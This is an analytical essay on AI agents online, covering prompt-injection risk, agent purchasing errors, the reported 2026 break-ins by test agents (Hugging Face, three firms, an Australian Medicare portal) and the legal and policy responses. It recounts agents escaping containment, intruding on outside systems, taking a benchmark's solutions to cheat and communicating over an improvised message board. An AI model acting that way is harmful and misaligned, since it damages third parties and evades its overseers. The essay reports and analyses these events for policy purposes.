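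A low rate of successful attacks can still produce many victims. Suppose that agents read 100 million pages a day, that one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and that 1% of the attacks succeed. Attackers would hijack 100 agents a day. Developers therefore add safeguards that don't depend on the model detecting the attack. ChatGPT requires the user to confirm a purchase, its cloud browser keeps passwords away from the model, and Meta's Muse needs a second agent's approval before it sends anything to the internet. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved.

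The case for exclusion is fairly good here. The harm usually happens at a different site from the one with the hidden text, and a bank that admits no agents can't lose its customers' money to a hijacked one. But a bank that admits agents can't easily pick out the hijacked ones, because a hijacked agent sends the same signature and cookie as before. The bank can refuse all agents or ask the customer to confirm each payment herself. If it sends her a confirmation code, it needs a channel that the agent can't read, because in Brave's demonstration Comet found the code by opening the user's email.

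### Mistakes with a user's money or data

An agent can also do damage without any attacker. OpenAI ran an early version of Operator on 100 typical tasks and counted 13 harmful or annoying errors. Eight were easy to undo within minutes. The other five were more serious and included an email to the wrong person, an order for the wrong food and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI didn't report how many errors people make on the same tasks, so the number is harder to judge.

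Confirmation requests prevent some of these errors. In a separate test on 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. But in February 2025, when Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, it bought a dozen and had them delivered for $31.43 without confirming with him first.

Some mistakes are harder for the user to notice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah et al., 2025) tested shopping agents in a mock online store that randomized the products' order, prices and labels. All the models favored products in the top row, although position is a poor guide to quality. Small changes to a product's description could also greatly increase its share of the agents' purchases. A user who confirms such a purchase sees a reasonable product at a reasonable price and has no reason to object.

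A shop has weak reasons to police these mistakes. It may refuse a careless agent that orders the wrong size, because it loses money when the customer returns the item. But it profits when an agent buys an overpriced filter and the customer keeps it. Exclusion therefore protects users only where their interests coincide with the shop's. Making developers pay for wrong orders would give them a more direct reason to fix their agents.

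### The break-ins of 2026

The most serious incidents involved agents that developers were testing, not agents that customers had sent to a shop. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, so that it could measure their full capabilities. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in the one piece of software that connected it to the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took solutions to the benchmark from its database.

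Nobody had told the agents to do this. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), objects to calling them rogue because they pursued the goal they had been given and cheated to reach it. About 700 agents took part, according to a complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), and Hugging Face counted roughly 17,000 actions.

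OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own security tests. It found that three Claude models had entered the live systems of three organizations in incidents going back to April (Moyo's *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, 2026). The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model reached a production database. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets (Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). Anthropic called this a failure of containment and contrasted it with OpenAI's case, in which the agents had broken out (Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, 2026). The contrast fairly describes the models' conduct, but it made little difference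 to the three organizations.

In the third case, an OpenAI agent was on a harmless assignment, researching public spending on medicines during a test run in June, when it entered an Australian government website with Medicare statistics. Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, reports that it reached aggregate health data and file names, and that OpenAI saw no sign that the agent had reached patients' personal details. Some of the files were not public, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). This case is the closest of the three to ordinary use, because a customer could give an agent the same task.

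These cases strongly support the first premise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used free public web tools and accounts at several other companies, partly as intermediate points and storage. Any of those companies could have interrupted them. But there are exceptions. California alleges that in one case OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to key systems at OpenAI itself, where no outside company could have refused them.

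The evidence for the second premise is much weaker. Hugging Face did detect and stop the intrusion. But *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), points out that two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. OpenAI has had to warn dozens of other organizations that its agents had been in their systems, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). An agent that signs in with someone's leaked password looks like that person, and an agent that uses a free web tool looks like any other visitor.

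### A break-in that perhaps nobody intended

An online shop that wants to keep out a shopping agent often struggles to show that the agent's developer entered its computers without permission. Hugging Face would have no such trouble with OpenAI. The agents came from OpenAI's own test systems, nobody had authorized them, and the investigation must have cost far more than $5,000. A ban on agents in Hugging Face's terms of service would have made no legal difference, because breaking into a database is illegal with or without a posted ban.

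The CFAA is difficult to apply here because it punishes a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorization. The Ninth Circuit held in the Comet case that an AI assistant is a tool and not a person, so the agent can't commit the offense. OpenAI's employees could, but they apparently intended the agents to attack targets inside the test, which was lawful. Anthropic's employees had even less intention of reaching outside systems, since they thought the connection was closed. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, several law firms have noted that no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

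Cohen and colleagues think the CFAA could still apply, because one of its provisions covers a person who "recklessly causes damage". A company that disables safeguards and leaves a path to the internet might well be reckless. But the provision, as they quote it, covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional.

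The best precedent that Cohen and colleagues cite is *United States v. Morris*, from 1991. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, although he had not meant to cause damage and did not direct the program after its release. The case shows that a person can commit the offense through software that acts without him. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI could reply that it built a closed environment to prevent that. The same objection applies to a second case they cite, in which a carmaker's remote update damaged a customer's car, because the carmaker meant to send the update.

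A prosecutor might answer that OpenAI wanted its agents to break into computers, and the agents merely chose the wrong ones. Criminal law accepts a similar argument when a man shoots at one person and hits another. But the shooter was already trying to commit a crime, whereas OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test targets.

The argument for intent would be stronger if a developer had seen agents leave its test environment and let them continue. OpenAI did receive a warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The decision looks bad in hindsight and is evidence that OpenAI misjudged a risk, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted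 agents to enter Hugging Face or knew that they would.

Accomplice liability does not close the gap either, because courts require a deliberate contribution to a crime and carelessness is not enough, according to an article in Just Security, an online journal on law and security. In June 2026 President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize hacking cases involving AI, but an executive order can't remove an element of the offense.

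British law has the same gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a developer's servers may well "cause" a computer to act, but the developer must also intend to secure access and know that the access is unauthorized. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the Act doesn't straightforwardly cover negligence or recklessness in designing or containing an agent.

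### Investigations and lawsuits

Hugging Face contacted law enforcement before it knew whose agents had broken in, according to the legal news site Above the Law. No prosecutor appears to have brought charges. Hugging Face has worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI. So the victim with the clearest claim for damages seems to have little interest in suing.

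State officials turned to consumer protection law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to examine whether its safety controls had violated the state's rules (Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). Delaware's justice department also served a subpoena, a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company (Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

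On September 29 a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI broke the CDAFA, California's hacking statute. It asks for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, but not for damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". LASST was not the victim of the hack, so it first has to persuade the court that it may sue. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack.

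LASST relies on AB 316, a California law that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out OpenAI's most obvious defense, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the CDAFA requires. A court could accept that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' actions and still find that it did not know about them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 on claims that don't require proof that anyone at the company intended a break-in. As Stanciuc describes the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. He wants an injunction, fines of $2,500 per violation and the profits from the practices he objects to. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing.

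The two sides may also disagree about how quickly OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Stanciuc reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true if the team had seen something odd on OpenAI's network but did not realize where the agents had gone.

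OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's disclosure partly supports the first point, but that point is a better argument for regulating the whole industry than for sparing OpenAI.

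### Negligence and known risks

In a negligence claim, the victim would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, but not that it intended the harm. Foreseeability is the easier part to prove. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that the paper introducing ExploitGym, which had OpenAI employees among its authors, appeared two months before the break-in. That paper reported that agents looked for flaws other than the assigned one. In one set of results, GPT-5.5 succeeded 210 times, but 90 of those successes did not count because it had used a different flaw. Taking an unintended route inside a test is very different from attacking another company, but after July 2026 no developer can plausibly call such an attack unforeseeable.

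Negligence claims have practical limits. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, and that rule may cover a break-in where the victim's only loss is the cost of investigating it. Victims who never notice the agent can't sue. The Australian government noticed only minor direct effects, which would hardly justify a lawsuit abroad, even though the same agent might have done serious damage on a different website.

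Another proposal is to punish developers that knew of the risk. This seems fair when a company has ignored repeated warnings, but making liability depend on knowledge also gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Anthropic discovered its three incidents by reviewing old tests without being asked. Two of the victims might never have learned of the intrusions otherwise. A law that treated the results of such a review mainly as evidence of guilt would discourage further reviews.

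Australia is considering an offense that avoids part of this problem. In November its government accepted 18 recommendations made after the Medicare breach. One suggestion was to make it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable precautions against harm that its model later causes, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Since 2011, Britain has had a similar offense for companies that fail to prevent bribery. A developer could not escape liability by remaining ignorant, because a reasonable developer would monitor its agents. The Australian government also plans a regulator that could penalize companies for reporting incidents late.

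It is hard to decide which steps are reasonable. OpenAI switched off its filters because a test with them on would not have shown what the models could do, which governments want developers to find out. A good rule would therefore allow such tests and set strict standards for containing them. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record in advance why they reduced a safeguard, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision. Such records would help careful companies defend themselves and help courts identify careless ones.

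These proposals all act directly on the developer, which makes more sense for preventing break-ins than relying on sites to refuse agents. The developer can see what its agents are doing before they reach anyone else's systems, while each outside company sees only a few requests from an unknown source.

### Whether a duty to identify agents would help

When Hugging Face first announced the intrusion, it could attribute the attack only to an outside AI agent, though it suspected a leading AI lab because of the agent's skill. OpenAI took several more days to confirm that the agents were its own. In Australia, the agent entered the Medicare website in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September. However, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails showing that some of the later delays happened in Canberra.

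A law could require every agent to carry a name traceable to its developer. *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, comparable to the registration of a particular aircraft. Anyone dealing with the system could look up information about it. Two of the paper's reasons fit the events of 2026 well. An investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and nobody may know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

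The duty would have worked for the Medicare agent if OpenAI had attached a name to every request that left its research tools. It would probably have failed at Hugging Face, because those agents reached the internet by a route that OpenAI didn't know existed. Software that adds names to requests on the official route doesn't label requests that take another route. A criminal who runs a freely available model on his own computer will ignore the duty.

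Compulsory names also cause problems for others. A journalist who uses an agent to check whether a shop shows different customers different prices can't do so if the agent announces itself, because the shop could show the agent a special page. An exception for research would help, as would a name that identifies only the developer to the site but lets an investigator trace the user after an incident.

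### Bans punish the agents that identify themselves

A site can easily block an agent that identifies itself, but an agent that sends an ordinary Chrome user-agent string usually gets in. A ban on all agents therefore drives customers away from honest developers while barely affecting dishonest ones. If this continues, developers will learn to hide their agents, and site operators will know less about their visitors. Perplexity's refusal to give Comet's assistant its own name fits this prediction.

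Amazon's block on Muse is the best evidence for the opposite effect. About three weeks later, some of Muse's requests carried Web Bot Auth signatures. Meta may have been planning this anyway, and even if the block was the reason, the signatures made Muse easier to recognize but didn't make it safer. Nothing suggests that Meta changed how Muse handles hidden instructions or passwords because a shop had blocked it. The safety measures OpenAI announced after July followed a public scandal and several investigations, and no site's ban played a part in them.

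The fourth premise becomes more plausible if sites offer access in return for good conduct. A shop could admit any agent whose developer accepts three conditions:

- the agent signs its requests, so that the shop knows who runs it;
- it stays below a set number of requests per minute;
- the developer names a contact who can stop the agent at any hour.

If an agent starts to order the same filter every few seconds, the shop can call the contact and, if nobody answers, reject that developer's signature until someone does. Developers have a reason to sign because signed agents get access that anonymous software doesn't. They also have a reason to fix a misbehaving agent, since it could lose that access everywhere it misbehaves. Shopify's higher limits for signed agents already work partly this way.

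The contact is probably the most useful of the three conditions. Speed limits help against an agent stuck in a loop, but they would have done little against the break-ins. Hugging Face's 17,000 actions in a little under two days come to about six a minute, spread over hundreds of agents. That rate would hardly stand out on a busy website, although the real traffic may have been heavier, since one action can involve many requests. The Claude model that scanned 9,000 targets may have sent very little traffic to each.

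The bargain also requires developers to trust the site. Identifying an agent lets the site exclude it, and a shop with its own shopping assistant might do so to block a competitor. Amazon's terms now require agents to identify themselves and to leave whenever Amazon tells them to, so a developer that identifies its agent has no guarantee of access. A site could make the offer more credible by promising in its terms to refuse identified agents only for listed reasons, such as fraud, excessive traffic or an unanswered call. European payment law imposes a similar limit on banks. Most shops have no such duty and may not want one, especially if they earn more from customers who browse the site themselves.
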